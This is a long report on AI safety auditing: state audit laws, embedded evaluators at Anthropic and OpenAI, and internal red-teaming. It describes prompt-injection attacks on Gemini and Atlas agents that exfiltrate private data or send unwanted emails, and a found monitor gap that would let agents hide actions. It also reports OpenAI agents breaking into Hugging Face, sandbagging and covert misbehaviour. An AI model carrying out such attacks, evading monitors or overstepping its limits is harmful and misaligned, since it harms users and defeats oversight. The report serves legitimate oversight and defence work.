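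This audit differs from an attack because it checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to make 500 attempts to get help with a biological weapon from each new model, and may release the model if fewer than 1% succeed. The red team makes 500 attempts, four succeed, and the company releases the model. An auditor who confirmed this from the records could report that the company had complied with that part of its framework. If outsiders later found a jailbreak that worked half the time, the auditor's report would still be correct. If the red team had stopped after 300 attempts, the auditor should report a deviation, even if all 300 had failed.

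An auditor could repeat some of the attacks to check the records. The law gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It doesn't mention access to the model itself, so a developer might argue that its logs are enough. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would make it harder to regrade a large sample of conversations.

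The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks. If the developer finds 500 attempts too expensive, it can change the number to 100, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The audit gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but it might also encourage them to make weaker ones.

### Who sees the Illinois report

The auditor gives the full report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The report must describe material deviations, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

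Even state officials may not see the whole report, because the law entitles them to request access "with redactions". The developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is sensible to remove a working jailbreak, but a developer might also try to remove the success rates of attacks on the model as trade secrets, and a reader would then learn that tests took place but not how the model did. The developer must explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

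Only the attorney general can sue. Violations include failing to have an audit or to comply with the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about bad publicity from a report that lists deviations than about the fine.

### What California's expert group recommended

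In his September order, Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to state law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration. One would require developers to have an IVO on site to regularly audit and evaluate them, an arrangement known as embedded evaluators. Another would require outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file.

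Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November 2026. According to the announcement, published in Random Length News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. They also want companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. That would go well beyond the laws of 2026, because outsiders would have to test the models as well as check the paperwork. The announcement doesn't specify that the tests must be adversarial.

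Neither this announcement nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a recommendation to place evaluators inside the companies. The proposal could still have a similar effect, because testing a model during training would require repeated access to unreleased versions.

The experts say the state should decide what counts as an adequate audit, with reference to national and international standards. Neither account includes a list of attacks, a minimum period of access or a pass mark. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. All of this needs new legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December.

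### The dispute over auditors paid by the companies they audit

All three laws let the developer choose its auditor and pay the bill, which invites the objection that critics made to AIUC's certificates.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman. Fathom proposes a regulated market in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers who opt in would receive some protection from liability. Freedman argues that technical judgments about a model should be separate from political decisions about how to act on those judgments. Competition would also give the licensed organisations a reason to develop better ways to measure safety.

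Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, calls this idea "catastrophically flawed". He argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that organisations seeking developers' business would provide the minimum the government demanded and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Like Zeltser, he points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. If one agency was reluctant to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank paying for the rating could go to another. The agencies had government approval too. An agency that refused would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away.

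Scholl adds that bad audits are not reliably punished. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Buyers may not demand strict audits either. Someone who buys a building wants it to be fireproof, but Scholl thinks some AI buyers might take a lenient audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

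Freedman does not appear to have answered Scholl in print, but his proposal contains a partial reply. The government, not the auditor, would set the required outcomes, and an auditor that failed to ensure them could lose its licence. This would help if failures were discovered quickly, but catastrophes are rare. If a careless auditor's clients together had a 1% chance of a disaster each year, there would be about a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years. The government would need some other way to find bad audits, such as having a second auditor repeat a sample of audits.

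SB 813 as enacted differs from the scheme Scholl criticizes because it offers no protection from liability in return for a certificate, so a lenient auditor has less to offer developers. Both SB 813 and SB 315 ban fees that depend on the audit's result. This removes the crudest form of pressure on auditors, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators who want companies "to let us back in", according to her comments in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. These remarks are better evidence of pressure than the comparison with rating agencies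 because they come from people who do this work, though they don't show that anyone has softened a finding.

### Ways to separate the payer from the auditor

One solution is a common fund that hires the evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie propose. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that governments contribute as well as companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

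Another option is to let developers pay for audits but not choose the auditor. California's experts recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Scholl discusses random assignment, which regulators considered for rating agencies, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. He may be too pessimistic, because a state could give more assignments to auditors whose findings held up when others repeated their work. Auditors would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. They would have to share their methods and results, which Siegel-Singh also recommends.

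The California experts propose a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. This could discourage thorough audits, because if the surcharge rose with the fee, it would be larger for a two-month audit than for a two-week one. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the same money without making careful audits more expensive.

None of these payment schemes would be enough if the developer still controlled access to the model, because even an evaluator with a guaranteed salary can't do much if the company cuts off contact. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish. With several groups, a developer would find it harder to exclude a critic quietly,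 and a group that missed an obvious weakness would risk another group finding it.

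## Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators working inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. These evaluators can examine unreleased models, training records and internal monitoring, and can question at least some of the people responsible for them. They study the models underneath products like the refund agent and how the developer handles those models. No law requires any of this, so each company agrees on terms with its evaluators, and the two companies' terms differ a lot.

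### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both promises came after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July.

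On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI said it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). An auditor could probably make such assessments by reading documents for a few weeks, much as Illinois will require, so the Accord calls for less than Altman promised.

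The difference matters because OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its evaluators in November. In his AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the announcement left out Altman's pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies,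 but generally aims to share such details after an internal review when the stakes are high enough.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the level of risk, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves only a few people at METR able to check the team's reasoning.

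Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will get less. The company is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. For now, Anthropic can stop any SecureBio review it dislikes.

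Of Anthropic's partners, the consulting company Accenture, announced on 18 September, has the job closest to adversarial testing. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team the models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic saying that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's" and that the exact details were "still being worked out". By October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage and more limited.

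Anthropic has also set out four criteria for evaluators. They need deep expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should have no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. Their access should extend to training and safeguards, and they should be free to publish.

Accenture doesn't fit the independence criterion very well. A public letter of 18 September, signed by more than 100 AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the leading developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it favours pooled or government funding in the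 long term, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

METR comes closer because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free access and computing from the companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators put examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic picked METR and negotiated the terms with it.

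### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in a post titled "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | Question | Material it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and selected staff |
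| METR | Did the model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of what it did in training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment miss? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What do the insides of a model reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

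Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It can teach bad habits if the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. METR will decide what to look for in the run and can change its methods as it goes. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour.

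Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims in two stages: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo the tools and computing power to run its own tests.

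Apollo can examine the claim about red-teaming by attacking the models itself. The claim about internal use concerns what models have already done, so Apollo has to rely on OpenAI's logs and monitors. If the monitors missed something, the logs might show no sign of a problem.

Goodfire's role is different, because OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the Frontier Model Forum would class it as supplementation.

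### Redactions and conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter than METR's with Anthropic on nearly every published point:

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the people Apollo may speak to |
| Withheld material | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
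| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Response to redactions | METR can object in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

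Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool failed for a weekend. Apollo could report the failure if it found a gap in the logs. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the failure, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer said.

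This rule is reasonable in some respects, because people misremember and an engineer may know only part of the story. Financial auditors also look for documents to support what staff tell them, but they normally decide for themselves when the evidence is good enough. Here, OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the report if no record supports it. Problems that leave no record, such as pressure to finish a safety review quickly, are the most likely to be left out.

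### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could hardly report a problem discreetly.

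None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said to "imagine being an 'employee'" with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to. Access to messages would help evaluators because staff write them for each other, not for an auditor. A chat from the week before a release might show that a test failed twice before it passed, while the final document reported only the pass.

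Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR's October proposal said that outside experimenters would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

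OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved, and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

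Ahmad's argument makes sense for a specific question, where METR may need thousands of records from one training run more than it needs to hear informal conversations among staff. But OpenAI largely decides in advance which questions and materials matter, so the evaluators are less likely to find a problem that nobody asked them about. On the published terms, the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, because it brings in credible evaluators to study important questions and OpenAI started it voluntarily.

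### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with its assessors. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside.

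The researchers say OpenAI fired them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

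OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

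The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both sides agree that the case involved the handling of information, but neither has published the messages in question. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That didn't happen. METR was one of the four assessors announced in November, though its task was narrower than it wanted.

The dismissals could still affect the quality of later evaluations. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely. If they are right, even an evaluator with permission to interview everyone would get guarded answers. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help, provided the company could not work out who had said what.

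### A pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already tried working inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises.

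The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

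This is the best published evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults that a developer's own staff missed. The work took two people about three weeks. It also matters for Apollo's work, because an absence of alerts is weak evidence that models behaved well while they could have avoided the monitor.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had. Apollo's later terms are better on this point.

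### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed parts of several. These reviews are closer to an audit than to an attack, because METR mainly examines whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion.

For a pilot review in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw the unredacted version and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had obtained by then: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

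In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the summary could not have spotted. METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

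METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report while working inside the company on a larger study. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

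### METR's study of how fast Anthropic is moving

In the larger study, METR examined whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published it on 5 November together with the August review. Anthropic says the study began well before its embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, though the methods are similar. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

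METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

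METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, a pace that doubled would have risen by about 20% without AI.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work.

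METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because inside access let METR include newer models that the public hasn't seen. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace.

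Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. It also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

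Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but a second group of evaluators could still read the evidence under the same confidentiality rules and report whether they agreed with METR.

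### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company's full range of systems, processes and risks.

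Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

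METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably allows an audit at AAL-2. The team can search internal systems instead of waiting for Anthropic to supply information, and can report on the company's practices as well as its models. The arrangement falls well short of AAL-4, because Anthropic controls the systems and METR would struggle to prove that nobody had hidden anything. SecureBio's review fits AAL-1, since it covers one chapter of a report and Anthropic must approve publication.

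OpenAI's arrangements are harder to place on the AAL scale. Apollo and METR will see source material that outside testers don't ordinarily get, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so their work might reach AAL-2 on those questions. As an assessment of the whole company, the programme looks more like AAL-1, because OpenAI chose the questions, the training run and most of the staff contacts. Transluce has access only to what OpenAI has approved in advance, which also suggests AAL-1. Goodfire's work may not belong on the scale if its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers.

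These are only estimates of what the terms allow, because the level depends on the audit the evaluators carry out. The scale also calls for some caution because its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know this work well but have an interest in how people rate it.

### What a certifier has that these evaluators lack

A certifier starts with fixed criteria. Anyone can read AIUC-1's requirements and compare two vendors that hold the certificate, at least roughly. The embedded evaluators work from questions instead, and these differ between companies. Apollo's four claims come closest to criteria, but a claim that strong red-teaming doesn't bring out bad behaviour doesn't specify how strong the red-teaming must be or how many failures would refute the claim.

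An advantage of open questions is that METR can investigate any strange result in a training run, while an auditor with a checklist may have no reason to look at it. This matters a lot because developers keep discovering new kinds of failure.

The evaluators have no accreditation for this work either, and the developer decides who is competent. Anthropic at least publishes its criteria, but it also judges whether an evaluator meets them. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of the leading developers, with different grades and specialties, and a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

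Finally, no embedded evaluator passes or fails a model. METR's May review accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. That result would have been awkward to turn into a certificate, because a plain "pass" would have left out the rejection, which was the more useful finding.

But a certifier's decision has consequences that an evaluator's opinion doesn't. A vendor that fails an audit doesn't get the certificate, and a customer can refuse to buy. METR suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic had set that threshold itself, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stands.

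## Continuous internal red-teaming at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work at companies whose own staff and programs already attack the models year-round. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published accounts of this work. Google DeepMind's figures are the most useful because they show that a company can make a model harder to attack and still overestimate the improvement.

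### How the cycle works

The team first chooses a forbidden result. For the refund agent, this might be a payment to any card except the one on the order. The definition has to be exact because the company will attack the agent thousands of times and needs a program to recognise each successful attack.

Another program, usually a language model, writes the attacks. It proposes a message, observes how the agent reacts, and revises the message until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful injections against its Gemini models by hand. But manual testing couldn't handle the randomness of the models' answers or keep up with new versions.

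The company then judges each attempt. A simple program can search the logs for forbidden actions, while companies often use a second language model to judge whether text is harmful.

The team then ranks the failures, since it can't fix everything at once. If one attack gets $200 out of the refund agent in 5% of attempts and another gets $5 in 60%, the first earns a thief $10 per attempt on average and the second $3, so the rarer failure is more urgent. It also matters how many people an attack can affect, and Shi and colleagues concentrate on attacks that somebody can write once and use against many people.

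Engineers can fix a failure by training the model to respond better, changing its instructions, adding a monitor, or restricting its tools. They then rerun the old attacks, because a repair can break something that used to work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how teams without such tests get stuck catching problems only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others.

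Finally, the team adds attacks that its own program didn't produce, from human testers, outside researchers and logs of real use.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Shi and colleagues describe tests of an assistant that can use email and a calendar. An attacker plants an instruction in an email or a meeting invitation, and the user asks for a summary of that message. The attack succeeds only if Gemini then uses a tool to pass on a private detail from the conversation, such as the user's passport number. Writing out the command without running it doesn't count.

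The researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario and held some back for the final test, so a successful attack had to work on conversations and private details that the attack program had never seen. In every scenario, at least one of the three attack methods succeeded on more than 70% of the test conversations against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. Creating a highly successful attack could cost less than $10.

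The team then used thousands of successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, pairing them with responses in which the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. It ran the three methods again and let them adapt to the new model. The results for passport numbers were:

| Scenario | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Branching search through plain-language attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% |
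| Email | One model writes attacks and another criticises them | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Search for random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Branching search through plain-language attacks | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | One model writes attacks and another criticises them | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Search for random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall across the six rows is 47 percentage points, but about 60% of it comes from the attacks with random-looking text. A real attacker would use whichever method works best, and the best method's success rate fell by almost half for email but hardly changed for the calendar. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain the difference. However, the success rate of the method with a critic fell more for the calendar than for email.

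Before running these attacks, the team tried an easier check, replaying 1,799 prompts that contained attacks written against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. Replaying old attacks is good for catching regressions, but it reveals little about what a new attacker could do. If a company showed an auditor only the fall from 92% to 18%, the figures would be accurate but very misleading.

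Adding a simple warning after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, helped more than the training did. In the calendar scenario, the strongest attack method then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But people sometimes want an assistant to send private details to someone they trust, so Google may not be able to use such a blunt instruction in a product. The researchers also tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so these figures don't show how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary user.

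### OpenAI's attacks on its Atlas browser and newer models

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. It can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't disclose the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has information that outside attackers lack.

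OpenAI says this attacker can draw the agent into harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users.

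OpenAI found a new class of attacks and updated the agent to resist them, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell whether the agent now resists 60% of these attacks or 99%. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

When Atlas came out in October 2025, users posted successful prompt injections on social media, even though OpenAI had started working on its defences long before the launch. Fortune (2025) reports one that let a web page make the agent replace the contents of the user's clipboard with malicious links.

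By July 2026, OpenAI had another automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026). The company trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI said it started the project because existing ways of red-teaming didn't scale and its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests. Their scores were too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one.

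Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones, which arrive in content that the agent reads. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, and someone who made 24 independent attempts at that rate would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Given the Gemini results, it may also matter whether the testers adapted the attacks to this model or reused old ones.

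New models can also be easier to jailbreak than old ones, which is the reason for testing every version. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and adds that the change only partly fixed the problem.

OpenAI also turns incidents into tests, including one modelled on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which cites The Verge, GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in under 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The two models probably differ in many ways, so the figures don't show which change helped.

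### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic describes its safeguards work as a cycle of writing usage policies, training and testing its Claude models, enforcing the policies in real time, and looking for new kinds of misuse. Attacks found in live use can then be used in the next round of training and tests.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. It also checked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's method, which was to draw a random sample of 1,000 records from those tests and use a model to grade them for sandbagging or refusals. Some of the records came from two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, which can help show whether a problem was already present earlier in training. Even if a perfect grader found nothing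 in a sample of this size, the true rate could still be about 0.4%.

METR's outside review found some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's wider alignment assessment of the same model had missed, and METR suspected there was more. METR agreed with Anthropic overall, but the missed cases show that a well-resourced internal team can overlook problems that outsiders notice.

Anthropic has since published its own criticism of how companies test for safety, *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026). It explains that these tests influence whether Anthropic releases a model, which safeguards it adds and what it trains the next model to do. The company writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evals are hard to build.

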